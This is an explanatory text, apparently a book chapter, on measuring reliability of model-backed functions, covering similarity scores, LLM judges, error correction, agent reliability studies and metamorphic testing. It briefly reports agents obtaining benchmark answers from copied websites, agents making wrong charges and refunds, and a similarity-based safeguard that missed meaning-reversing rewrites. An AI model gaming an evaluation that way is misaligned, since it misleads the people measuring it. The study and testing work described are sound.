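Developers can also compare the embeddings of two outputs. The usual measure is *cosine similarity*, which for two lists of numbers *a* and *b* is

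cos(a, b) = Σ a_i b_i / (√Σ a_i² × √Σ b_i²)

The cosine similarity of two answers' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent their meaning, equals 1 when the lists point in exactly the same direction. Developers choose a threshold, say 0.9, and count pairs of answers that score above it as equivalent. This usually separates a reply about a broken kettle from one about opening hours.

But changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a faithful paraphrase may change nearly every word. "We will refund you within 30 days" and "We will refund you after 30 days" share six of their eight distinct words, or 75%. The first sentence and "Expect your money back in thirty days or less" share only one of fifteen, or 7%. A score that depends heavily on wording may therefore accept the altered promise and reject the faithful paraphrase.

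In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) tested a safeguard in a working system that compared each rewritten instruction with the original and raised an alarm if their similarity fell below 0.60. It missed all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One of them changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" for patients with chest tightness and scored 0.96. A higher threshold wouldn't have helped much, because these 56 rewrites scored between 0.83 and 0.9997 and the faithful ones between 0.87 and 0.99.

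Frias's test sets were small and had only one annotator, but Hoche and colleagues found the same weakness with 1,000 pairs. They changed the key fact in a correct answer, for example from Charles Darwin to Alfred Wallace, and kept the rest of the sentence. The average similarity between the original and changed answers was 0.91.

Embeddings do contain some of the missing information. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared about the same proportion of words, the two best embedding models scored the paraphrase higher 79% to 90% of the time. Hoche and colleagues trained an embedding model to recognise answers that state the same fact. It lowered the average score of the pairs with a changed fact from 0.91 to 0.45, and gave the short and long correct answers an average of 0.80. But these pairs came from the same collection of questions as its training data, so it might do worse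 on refund decisions.

### A language model as judge

The developers can also ask a language model whether two outputs are equivalent. They would give it the refund policy, the customer's message, both outputs and the shop's definition of equivalence, and ask it to answer "same" or "different". With this context, the model can recognise that the reasons in calls 1 and 3 describe the same damage, and that a deadline matters when it applies to a refund.

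Judges tend to be more accurate than embeddings. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to decide whether two reviewers had made the same criticism of a scientific paper. On 164 pairs with labels based on experts' comments, six judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, were 89% to 93% accurate. Two embedding models reached 77% and 81%, even though the researchers had chosen their thresholds using the same pairs. In *Edit Recommendation*, the judge took three votes on each pair, and its majority verdict agreed with a person on 93 of 100 pairs. Split votes were a useful warning, as the person agreed with only two of the four verdicts reached by two votes to one.

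Small changes in a claim's strength are harder to catch. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, took 80 short passages and changed one qualifier in each, such as "often" to "always" or "roughly" to "exactly". Four models judged whether the result kept the original meaning. In one condition, the rest of the passage stayed the same. In another, a model had reworded everything except the changed sentence. The final condition used the same rewrites, but the prompt told the judge to check specific points, such as frequency, certainty and scope. The table shows how often each judge wrongly approved the change:

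| Judge | Only the qualifier changed | Rest of the passage reworded | Reworded, with a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |

Two outputs of `decide_refund` will usually differ in wording throughout, and the judges made the most mistakes in such cases. In one case, DeepSeek approved a rewrite but described the change in it as a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". Because a judge can mention a difference and still misjudge its importance, the shop's prompt should list the differences that matter, such as deadlines, amounts, conditions and what the customer must do next.

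A checklist may also make a judge too strict. When given the checklist, GLM rejected eight of 77 passages whose only change was an added heading. Kaliutau didn't test complete, faithful paraphrases, so the experiment can't show how often the checklist would make a judge reject them. None of the four judges is among the strongest current models, and a stronger one might need the checklist less.

A judge instructed to be lenient can accept answers that differ in meaning. In *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), judges following a rule that tolerated minor changes in meaning accepted between 52% and 88% of small planted factual changes, though some of these were trivial. When the researchers showed the judges the accepted edits again in a different order, they accepted only 86% to 94% of them. A judge is also a model-backed function, so irrelevant details can change its verdicts.

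### Why near matches do not form neat groups

Developers who collect many outputs often want to group them by meaning. This works cleanly if equivalence is *transitive*, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Exact matching is transitive, but matching within a tolerance isn't. With a tolerance of one penny, £20.00 matches £20.01 and £20.01 matches £20.02, but £20.00 doesn't match £20.02.

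Descriptions of damage can drift in the same way. A judge might accept "The base is cracked" and "The base is damaged" as the same reason, then accept "The base is damaged" and "The base is scratched". The shop might well pay for a crack but not a scratch.

Farquhar and colleagues avoid comparing every pair of answers by assuming that equivalence is transitive. Their method compares each new answer with one member of each existing group and starts a new group if none matches. Equivalence within a tolerance isn't transitive, so the groups can depend on the order of the answers. For example, a function might return £20.00, £20.01 and £20.02, with a tolerance of one penny. If £20.01 comes first, all three amounts form one group. If £20.00 comes first, £20.01 joins it, but £20.02 is compared with £20.00 and starts a new group.

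*VISTA* (2026) compares every pair and puts two answers in the same group if a chain of matches connects them. The order of the answers then makes no difference, but a long enough chain of one-penny steps would put £20 and £25 together. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) starts with the most probable answer and compares later ones with the most probable member of each group. This gives a sensible order and prevents long chains, but two answers can still share a group without matching each other.

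Rounding every amount to the nearest ten pence would restore transitivity but create arbitrary boundaries. £20.06 would be grouped with £20.14 but not with £20.04.

The shop can measure how often its answers change by counting the pairs of outputs that differ in meaning, without sorting the outputs into groups. For ten outputs, this takes at most 45 comparisons. A mistaken comparison then affects only one pair, whereas with groups it can merge two large groups or split one.

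### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Even an accurate judge can overstate how often answers differ in meaning. Suppose developers compare 10,000 pairs of outputs, and 200 of them, or 2%, differ. The judge misses 10% of the different pairs and wrongly flags 3% of the equivalent ones, so it flags 180 of the 200 different pairs and 294 of the 9,800 equivalent pairs, or 474 in all. The reported rate is about 4.7%, more than twice the true rate, and 62% of the flagged pairs are false alarms.

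If the developers know the judge's error rates, they can work backwards. Let *d* be the true share of different pairs, *s* the share of different pairs that the judge flags, and *f* the share of equivalent pairs that it flags. The reported rate *r* is then

r = d × s + (1 − d) × f

and solving for *d* gives

d = (r − f) / (s − f)

In the example, (0.0474 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) = 0.02, which is the true rate of 2%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen.

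To estimate *s* and *f*, people label a sample of pairs without seeing the judge's verdicts. If the judge flags 90 of the 100 pairs they label as different, the estimate of *s* is 90%. If it flags 9 of the 300 pairs they label as equivalent, the estimate of *f* is 3%. But when only 2% of pairs differ, they would need to label about 5,000 random pairs to find 100 different ones. They could instead create different pairs by editing outputs, as Kaliutau did, but the judge may detect those differences more or less often than natural ones.

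The corrected rate is very sensitive to *f*. It would be 3.1% if the judge had flagged 6 of the 300 equivalent pairs instead of 9, and 0.9% if it had flagged 12. Any range the developers report should therefore include the uncertainty about the judge, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a method for this. The correction also becomes unstable when *s* and *f* are close together, because it then divides by a small number.

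Kim and colleagues applied this correction to real data, using a judge about as accurate as the one in the example. They were looking for matches between reviewers' criticisms rather than differences, but the arithmetic is the same. The judge, GPT-5.4, identified 87.1% of matching pairs and wrongly matched 3.2% of the others. It matched 6.0% of pairs from different human reviewers, which the correction lowered to 3.4%, with a 95% interval from 0% to 7.7%. None of the pairs in their labelled sample consisted of two human-written criticisms, so they had to assume that the judge's error rates were the same for such pairs.

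Another correction doesn't require searching for pairs that differ in meaning. Suppose people label 1,000 pairs chosen at random from 10,000 and find that 1.9% differ, while the judge flags 4.5% of those 1,000 and 4.74% of all 10,000. The developers add the difference between the two judge figures to the human figure, which gives 1.9% + (4.74% − 4.5%), or about 2.1%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes a refinement called PPI++, which multiplies the adjustment by a factor chosen to make the estimate less variable.

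Adding more judges doesn't replace the hand-labelled sample. Agreement between judges can't reveal a bias they share (Zhao, 2026, *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*).

The shop also needs separate error rates for repeats and variants. The reason may mention the order number, so two variants can return "Order 48213 arrived damaged" and "Order 48214 arrived damaged". These are equivalent, because each customer learns the same thing about their own order, but a judge might flag the different numbers. Repeats share an order number and would not be flagged for this, so the order number would appear to affect the function's answers even if it didn't. The developers can prevent this by replacing the number with a placeholder before the comparison. They should replace it only where it matches the number in that request, because otherwise they would hide a reply that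 gave a customer details of someone else's order.

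## Reliability: whether inputs that mean the same get answers that mean the same

A model-backed function is *reliable* to the extent that it gives equivalent outputs for repeated or equivalent inputs. Developers can measure this by sending pairs of requests that should get the same answer and calculating the percentage of pairs whose outputs are equivalent. If 970 of 1,000 pairs match, the function's reliability is 97% and its disagreement rate is 3%.

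The rate is hard to interpret without a description of the pairs. `decide_refund` might give matching answers on 99% of repeats but on only 96% of pairs with different order numbers, and the shop would want both figures. The rate also depends on what the developers compare, since comparing reasons as well as decisions can lower the rate but never raise it. They should leave out pairs in which either response is unusable, because unusable responses already count against availability.

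### Three meanings of the word

In measurement theory, an instrument is *reliable* if repeated measurements give the same reading, and *valid* if the reading reflects what the user wants to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high is reliable but not valid. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) applies this distinction to coding agents, programs in which a language model edits software by running a series of commands. The definition above extends reliability from repeated inputs to inputs that mean the same.

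Engineers use a wider sense, operational reliability, which counts as failures both timeouts and wrong denials that the function repeats every time. The international standard that Zhao cites defines it for a given time and given conditions. Reliability is separate from safety. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* that a system that often fails harmlessly is safe but unreliable, and that a system that rarely fails is still unsafe if those failures are catastrophic.

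Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, developed a framework at Princeton University that draws on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It has four parts:

- *Consistency*: whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task.
- *Robustness*: whether it still succeeds when wording, data formats or tools change.
- *Predictability*: whether its stated confidence matches its success.
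- *Safety*: how often it breaks rules, and how much harm results.

They leave out availability because it depends on the servers rather than on the agent's behaviour. The table shows how each approach would treat some faults in `decide_refund`.

| Fault | Reliability as agreement | Operational reliability | Princeton framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request times out | Not counted | Failure | Left out |
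| The same request gets "approve", then "deny" | Disagreement | Failure when the answer is wrong | Lower consistency |
| A rephrased message gets a wrong denial | Disagreement | Failure | Lower robustness |
| The same wrong denial comes back every time | Not counted | Failure | Lower accuracy, a separate score |
| The model states 95% confidence in a wrong answer | Not counted | Failure | Lower predictability |

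Operational reliability matters most to the shop, but a single figure for it combines faults that need different remedies. A retry may fix a timeout but not a denial that comes back every time. Agreement between answers is also easier to measure, because developers don't need to know which answer is right. It is therefore useful to reserve "reliability" on its own for agreement and to measure availability and correctness separately.

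### Why one property does not guarantee another

Suppose the shop tests a version of `decide_refund` with one message about a cracked kettle and 20 order numbers. The function always approves 18 of the orders and always denies the other two, however often those customers resend their requests. It is deterministic, so repeats agree 100% of the time. But the 20 orders form 190 pairs, and the decisions differ in 36 of them, or 19%.

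Another version of the function approves every damaged parcel but words its reason differently each time. If the reasons all mean the same thing, the function is completely reliable, even though its text isn't deterministic.

A third version approves every request in the same words. It is deterministic and reliable, but if 30% of customers have simply changed their minds, it gives that 30% the wrong answer. Any of these versions could also time out on half of its requests without changing how often its usable answers agree.

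Because the definition of reliability includes repeats of the same input, a perfectly reliable function makes deterministic decisions, even if its text varies. A deterministic function can still be unreliable, because it may give different decisions for variants of an input.

Testing only variants can also hide the cause of a disagreement. A function that ignored the order number and approved 90% of requests at random would disagree on 18% of variants, almost the same rate as the function that always denied the same two orders out of 20. Repeating identical inputs would distinguish the two, because only the random function would disagree on repeats, again 18% of the time.

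### Is nondeterminism the problem?

The blog post *Nondeterminism's not the problem* makes a related argument about models that write code. It rejects the comparison programmers often make between these models and compilers, but argues that sceptics usually reject it for the wrong reason, which is that compilers are deterministic and models aren't.

The author imagines a compiler that chooses at random which of the processor's registers, its small internal storage slots, will hold each value. The compiled file would be different every time, but the program would still do the same thing, so programmers would lose nothing. The author then shows that a language model can be made to repeat itself. A short script asks a small Llama model for a one-sentence story about a broken robot, once at temperature zero, once with a fixed seed and once with neither. When the script is run a second time, only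 the request with neither setting produces a new story. The author predicts that programmers who used a repeatable model to write code would still have all the usual problems.

According to the post, the real difference is that programming languages have *semantics*, rules that fix what each program means, and prompts don't. The Java specification defines how code behaves in 892 pages. If a correctly written program behaves differently, the fault lies in the Java tools and someone can fix it. A model that misreads a prompt violates no such specification. Giving prompts exact semantics would turn them into a programming language, and developers would still need another tool to check that the model had followed the rules.

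The argument's main point is sound, but the author overstates it by calling determinism "completely irrelevant". The imaginary compiler is useful only because its random choices never affect what the program does. It resembles the version of `decide_refund` that rewords its reasons. A compiler that chose at random between "less than" and "less than or equal to" would be useless.

A deterministic model is more reliable than a nondeterministic one when the same request is repeated, although the post also describes it as "just as untrustworthy and unreliable". With the earlier 60–30–10 split between "approve", "deny" and "escalate", two repeats disagree 54% of the time, and always picking the most likely decision reduces this to zero. It also reduces the error rate from 40% to zero on requests where "approve" is right, but raises it from 70% to 100% where "deny" is right.

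Two runs of a script are weak evidence that a model is deterministic. Thinking Machines Lab got 80 different completions from 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero. Such settings don't guarantee determinism, but the argument holds without that guarantee, because even a perfectly repeatable model could misread a prompt.

A programming language's semantics also require a compiler to give equivalent programs equivalent output. Java's semantics, for example, require a correct compiler to treat a program with renamed local variables as equivalent to the original, but nothing forces a model to treat order 48213 like order 48214. Still, the shop's developers know more about their function's output than the post suggests. The schema limits the decision to three values, the refund policy determines which one is right in most cases, and tests can estimate how often the function follows the policy.

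### What disagreement reveals about errors

Disagreement sets a lower limit on the error rate, which developers can calculate without knowing any of the right answers. Suppose each request has only one acceptable meaning. If two equivalent inputs get answers that mean different things, at least one of the answers must be wrong. Let *D* be the share of pairs that disagree, *e*₁ the error rate on the original inputs and *e*₂ the error rate on the repeats or variants. Since every disagreement contains at least one error,

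D ≤ e₁ + e₂

and dividing by two gives

(e₁ + e₂) / 2 ≥ D / 2

The average error rate is therefore at least half the disagreement rate. If 6% of pairs disagree, at least 3% of the answers are wrong. This holds whether or not the two answers in a pair are independent.

The limit can be close to the true error rate. For the function that denies two orders out of 20, the disagreement rate of 18.9% implies that at least 9.5% of answers are wrong, and the true rate is 10%. The limit is further below the true rate when both answers in a pair are often wrong. With the 60–30–10 split, the limit is 27%, while the true error rate is 40% if "approve" is right and 70% if "deny" is.

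If developers know the error rate on one set of messages, they can calculate a minimum error rate for the other without checking it. Suppose staff have checked the original messages and found 1% of the decisions wrong. If changing the order number changes 6% of the decisions, at least 5% of the decisions on the changed messages must be wrong.

The function that approves everything gives matching answers to every pair, however many of those answers are wrong. But a low error rate does limit disagreement. If a function is wrong on 1% of originals and 1% of variants, at most 2% of the pairs can disagree.

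The limit applies only to the inputs the developers tested, so it holds for real customers' requests only if the tested inputs resemble them. The developers also need to correct the disagreement rate for the judge's mistakes. In the earlier example, the measured rate was 4.7% when the true rate was 2%. Without the correction, they would conclude that at least 2.4% of answers were wrong, when the evidence supported a minimum of only 1%.

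The argument fails when a request has several acceptable answers. If the shop's policy allows the function either to approve or to escalate a claim for a slightly scratched kettle, two outputs can differ without either being wrong. Let *m* be the share of pairs in which the answers differ but both are acceptable. The limit becomes

(e₁ + e₂) / 2 ≥ (D − m) / 2

If 6% of pairs disagree, and both answers are acceptable in two thirds of those pairs, the limit falls from 3% to 1%. To estimate *m*, someone has to read a sample of the disagreements and decide which answers are acceptable.

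Such disagreements may still matter, because two customers with the same scratch would be treated differently for no reason the shop could give. Rabanser and colleagues warn that inconsistent refund decisions can damage a company's reputation and expose it to legal claims. The shop could add a rule, such as escalating every scratch. In other products, variety is useful. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a brainstorming tool, which would be poor if it produced the same ideas every time.

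### How often a particular user meets a failure

A function's error rate depends on the requests it receives. Engineers describe these with an *operational profile*, the probability distribution of the requests that a system will meet in use. They also need an *oracle*, the procedure that decides whether an output is acceptable. Zhao combines the two into a *failure probability on demand*:

Σ P(x) × O(x, f(x))

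Here P(x) is the probability of request *x*, f(x) is the function's output, and O is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. In safety standards, the term covers only dangerous failures, but the same sum works for other kinds of failure.

Suppose `decide_refund` fails on 1% of clear complaints and 20% of vague ones. It would fail on 2.9% of complaints at a shop where 90% are clear, and on 10.5% at a shop where half are. Zhao reports a similar gap for GPT-4o, which scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. Its estimated reliability therefore depended heavily on how often users were assumed to need each kind of reading.

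For the same reason, the number of faults in a program is a poor guide to how often it fails. Zhao cites a 1984 study by Adams of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once every 5,000 years. Fixing 100 of these would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that caused a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. A tester who searches for strange inputs that break `decide_refund` may find useful bugs without learning how often customers will meet them.

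An operational profile usually lists types of request rather than every possible message. "The customer reports a damaged item" might be one type, although customers will express it in thousands of ways. This need not matter for ordinary software, since a calculator that ignores spaces treats "17+25" and "17 + 25" alike. It can matter for a model, so Zhao adds a second distribution, K(x | d), which gives the probability that a particular group of users will express request type *d* as the exact input *x*. The failure probability then becomes

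Σ_d P(d) × Σ_x K(x | d) × Pr(failure | x)

Suppose 95% of customers with damaged items describe the damage plainly, and the function fails on 0.5% of their messages. The other 5% describe it in a roundabout way, and the function fails on 20% of theirs. Overall, the function fails on about 1.5% of messages about damaged items, but a developer who tested only plain messages would estimate 0.5%.

The hard part is finding out how customers write. Zhao notes that Sclar and colleagues found accuracy differences of up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats for a Llama 2 model, but that result doesn't measure how often users' own formatting causes failures. A model can generate paraphrases, but someone still has to check that they mean the same as the original request and estimate how common each kind is. A random sample of real messages already contains this variation, so developers who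 test on one shouldn't add it again.

Zhao gives an example of a complete claim about a customer-support model. The claim specifies the group of customers, the version of the service and the unit, which is one conversation about a billing dispute. To accept the service, the company must be 95% confident that the probability of a serious failure is below 2.5%. The estimated probability is 1.8%, but the upper confidence limit is 2.9%, so the evidence isn't good enough. The numbers are invented, and researchers haven't yet validated the whole approach in practice.

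### The chance of many good answers in a row

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues extend the calculation from one request to many. In their model, HIP-LLM, reliability is the probability that a language model will complete a specified number of future tasks without a failure, under a stated operational profile. If each task fails with probability *p*, and the *n* tasks are independent, this is

R(n) = (1 − p)^n

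If `decide_refund` has a 1% probability of failing on each request, the chance that it handles 100 requests without a failure is about 37%. If the probability is 0.1%, the chance is about 90%.

The researchers restrict the model to tasks that start in a fresh session, with no memory of earlier ones. `decide_refund` meets this condition because it builds a new prompt for every call, although a fault on the provider's servers could still affect many requests at once.

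Developers also need to allow for uncertainty in *p*. Suppose 99 of 100 test requests succeed. Putting 99% into the formula gives a 37% chance that the next 100 will all succeed. But the true success rate could easily be 97%, which would make the chance only 5%. If developers treat all success rates as equally likely before the test, then average over them, weighting each by how well it fits the test result, the answer is about 25%. HIP-LLM uses a range of starting assumptions instead of one and reports the range of answers. It also uses results on one kind of task to inform estimates for related kinds, such as programming in Python and in C++.

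To find the chance that a caller gets a good answer, developers also need to include availability:

Pr(good answer) = Pr(usable response) × Pr(acceptable | usable)

If 99.5% of requests get a usable response and 98% of those responses are acceptable, then 97.5% of requests get a good answer. Calculating the 98% from all requests, rather than only those with usable responses, would count timeouts twice.

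This formula doesn't include determinism or reliability, but when each request has only one acceptable answer, the disagreement rate limits how many answers can be acceptable. If the disagreement rate is 6% on representative pairs, at most 97% of usable responses can be acceptable on average. With 99.5% availability, at most 96.5% of requests can get an acceptable answer.

### What the Princeton study measured

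Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that agents answer by browsing the web, reading files and running code. τ-bench simulates customers who ask an airline for bookings, cancellations and refunds, and checks whether the agent leaves the database in the right state. The team used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

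Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero if the model allowed it. GPT-4o then wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations. In further tests, the researchers made tools fail at random or changed the names and formats in the data. They asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task, and used GPT-4o to judge safety from the records. This produced twelve measures:

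| Part of the framework | Measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether runs of a task all succeed or all fail; whether they use the same mix of actions; whether the actions come in the same order; how much cost and time vary |
| Robustness | Accuracy with tool faults, with changed formats and with paraphrases, each divided by normal accuracy and capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Whether confidence matches the success rate; whether successes get higher confidence than failures; a score that combines both |
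| Safety | The share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule; how serious the violations were |

For a task that succeeds in a share *p* of its runs, *outcome consistency* is

(2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, and 0.36 if four of the five succeed. In the researchers' example, an agent approves the same refund three times and denies it twice, which scores 0.04 whichever decision is right. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's website, an earlier version of the formula mistakenly gave zero to every task whose runs didn't all agree.

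Average outcome consistency on the tracker ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. The formula implies that when the least consistent agent runs the same task twice, one run succeeds and the other fails about 28% of the time. For the most consistent agent, this happens about 8% of the time. Princeton's *Agent* page lists GPT-5.5's overall consistency as 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other.

The main finding is that reliability improved much more slowly than accuracy. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Tool faults and changed formats had little effect on most agents, but paraphrases lowered some models' accuracy much more than others'. Newer models' confidence was closer to their average success rate, but on GAIA it was no better at predicting which tasks they would fail. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. On τ-bench, wrong charges and refunds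 were the most common safety violation.

Whether reliability improves "much more slowly" depends partly on the scale. The tracker's overall reliability score, which leaves out safety, runs from 0.69 to 0.87, while accuracy runs from 17% to 80%. Many of the robustness scores were already close to 1, so they could hardly rise. Moving from 0.69 to 0.87 also closes more than half the gap to a perfect score.

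Outcome consistency also depends on accuracy. The least accurate of the 15 agents on the tracker, at 17%, has the fifth-highest outcome consistency because it fails most tasks every time. An agent with 17% accuracy cannot score below about 0.44 for outcome consistency, whereas one with 50% accuracy can score zero.

The scores also miss some changes that matter to a caller. Five different wrong answers to a GAIA question count as perfectly consistent because every run failed. Robustness compares average accuracy, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. If paraphrasing made ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, the score would be a perfect 1. Aditi's experiment with renamed chip designs showed how many changes an average can hide.

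Some of the paraphrases may not be equivalent to the originals. The researchers removed very short ones but describe no check that the rest kept their meaning. In one example, the task is to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One paraphrase names the city ("the population of paris"), so the agent no longer has to work out which city is meant.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they used only two benchmarks, with one agent program for each, and that GPT-4o's safety judgments may be unreliable. They add that running agents at temperature zero may make them look more reliable than they would be at settings chosen for accuracy. They also found that agents could get GAIA's answers, for example from websites that host copies, and blocked the routes they discovered.

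The tracker still lists 15 agents. The newest are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all from April or May 2026. The tracker has no results for Claude Opus 4.8 or later models. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate measures because current agents are far from perfect, though they acknowledge that an agent with 100% accuracy would also be consistent. At 60% accuracy, one agent might fail the same 40% of tasks every time, while another fails at random. A company could give its staff the tasks that the first agent always fails, but it couldn't do this with the second agent because it wouldn't know in advance which tasks would fail.

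### Agents that are consistently wrong

A company can redirect the difficult tasks only if it can identify them. Mehta shows that consistent failures can easily go unnoticed. Four models each tried to fix 50 real bugs from five Python projects, five times per bug at a temperature of 0.5. For each run, Mehta recorded whether the agent submitted a code change and whether the change passed the project's tests.

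| Model | Runs with a submitted change | Runs that passed the tests | Bugs with five submissions and no passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 |

On 19 bugs, GPT-5 submitted a change every time and never passed. Those bugs account for 68% of its failed runs, and the corresponding figure for Llama 4 is 80%. A team that monitored only whether the agent submitted a change would miss these failures. Gemini submitted least often but passed more often than GPT-5, so the number of submissions was a poor guide to which model was better.

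In one case, the astronomy library Astropy silently converted certain data when a user added them to a table. The correct fix was to remove the conversion. In all five runs, Claude misread the bug report, kept the conversion and added a warning. GPT-5 made the same mistake, and none of its five changes passed either.

Mehta argues that agents usually repeat the same mistake in such cases, but the measurements are weaker evidence than the Astropy example. They compare the similarity of failed fixes for the same bug with that of fixes for unrelated bugs, and any two attempts at the same bug are likely to be more alike because they edit the same code. For GPT-5, the average text overlap was 0.27 out of 1 for the same bug and 0.01 for unrelated bugs, so the mistakes could still be quite different. "Confident" in the title refers to submitting a change, since Mehta didn't ask the agents how sure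 they were.

Outputs can vary in form and still do the same job. Across five runs, Claude's changes to the same bug had the lowest average overlap of the four models, at 0.13, yet it fixed 27 of the 50 bugs in every run.

Simple instructions didn't help much. When Mehta told the agents to explain the bug before editing, Claude's pass rate went from 65.2% to 64.8% and GPT-5's from 44.4% to 46.0%. When GPT-5 was told to write a failing test first, its pass rate was 44.0%. In a smaller experiment with ten bugs, Mehta repaired the code but still gave the agents the old bug reports. Each of the four models changed the correct code in 60% to 90% of runs.

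The study covers only 50 Python bugs and one simple agent program, and newer models have replaced most of those it tested, so its percentages may not apply elsewhere. But `decide_refund` could misread a sentence in the refund policy just as consistently. Repeats, variants and majority votes would then all produce the same wrong decision, so staff would need to check some of the decisions that never change.

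## Testing: telling the effect of an irrelevant change from ordinary variation

One approval and one denial, as in the refund log, can't show whether the order number affects the decision. To find out, the shop's developers need to measure how often the decision changes when the order number changes and how often it changes when nothing changes in the request.

### Tests that need no right answer

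An ordinary software test compares a program's output with a known right answer. Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed a method for programs whose answers are hard to check in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998). One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route through a network. On a large network, it is hard to tell whether a route is the shortest. But if every link has the same length in both directions, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. The tester runs the program both ways, and if the two distances differ, the program has a fault.

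The general form is a *metamorphic relation*, a rule that links several inputs to their outputs:

R_in(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), f(x₂))

A test can check a rule that inputs related in one way must produce outputs related in another. For `decide_refund`, the rule could be that two requests differing only in their order numbers must get the same decision. The developers write the rule once and can apply it to every request in their log.

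Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList*, adapted the idea to software that processes language. Their *invariance tests* make a change that shouldn't affect the answer, and their *directional tests* make one that should shift it in a known direction. They used tweets to airlines to test commercial services that rate how positive a text is. Swapping one place name for another, such as Cuba for Canada, changed the rating in 7% of cases for Microsoft's service, 15% for Amazon's and 21% for Google's. In one directional test, adding an insult such as "You are lame" to the tweet made Google's rating noticeably more positive in 35% of cases.

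### False alarms

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, using 36 relations. About 18% of the tests failed. The researchers read more than 900 of the failures and judged 62% to be real faults and 38% to be false alarms. The false-alarm rate ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task, according to *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes their software.

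The most common cause of false alarms was an edit that did not do what the relation required. Under one relation, a misspelling should make no difference, but the software turned "the capital of Chile" into "the apitpul of Chile". Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs, such as when a similarity score failed to match two ways of saying the answer was unknown. *LGMT* (2026), which derives its tests from formal logic, similarly divides false reports into those caused by text that no longer matches the intended logic and those caused by the parser misreading an answer.

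Random variation can also make a test fail, and checking the edit and the comparison won't reveal this. Cho and colleagues reran all 99,099 failed tests nine times. Including the first run, 62% failed at least six times out of ten and 28% failed every time. The researchers conclude from this that random variation is not a major concern. But a test can fail in most runs even when the edit has no effect. With the earlier 60–30–10 split between "approve", "deny" and "escalate", two identical requests disagree 54% of the time.

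One of the study's 36 relations sends the same input again unchanged, and it failed 10% of the time. The relation that paraphrases the input failed 17% of the time. The two figures come from different mixtures of tasks, so the difference is only a rough estimate of what paraphrasing adds. Still, many of the failures would probably have happened without any edit. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that studies often run each test only once or a few times, and it calls for repeated runs and significance tests.

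### A protocol for the refund function

To measure the effect of the order number, the shop's developers could do the following:

1. Draw 300 requests at random from the shop's log.
2. Make a variant of each by changing only the order number, and have refund staff check that it still calls for the same decision.
3. Send each original twice and each variant twice, which makes 1,200 calls, and shuffle all the calls into one random order.
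4. Reduce each output to the part that matters, which is the decision and perhaps the meaning of the reason.
5. For each request, compare how often original and variant disagree with how often repeats disagree.

The shuffling in step 3 matters because a hosted model changes over time. If the developers sent all the originals one night and all the variants the next, a busier server or an updated model could cause a difference that looked like an effect of the order number. They should also use the same settings as the live function and turn off any cache of answers. A cache would make repeats agree perfectly, so every random change between original and variant would look like an effect of the order number.

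In step 4, the person or model comparing the reasons shouldn't know which outputs came from variants. The developers count timeouts and other unusable responses separately, but they should still check whether that count differs between originals and variants. Otherwise they would miss an order number that caused refusals.

Running the test with no change shows whether the procedure works. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a *null test*. The difference between two samples from the same model should be near zero. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of compressed models, similarly reruns the uncompressed model with different batch sizes and input orders to count how many decisions change without compression.

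Skipping the repeats saves half the calls but can be badly misleading. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that differences between repeats of the same prompt accounted for 34% of the variation in the number of ideas a model produced, while differences between prompts accounted for only 4%. If a developer had tried each prompt once, the differences between the results would have been mostly due to chance.

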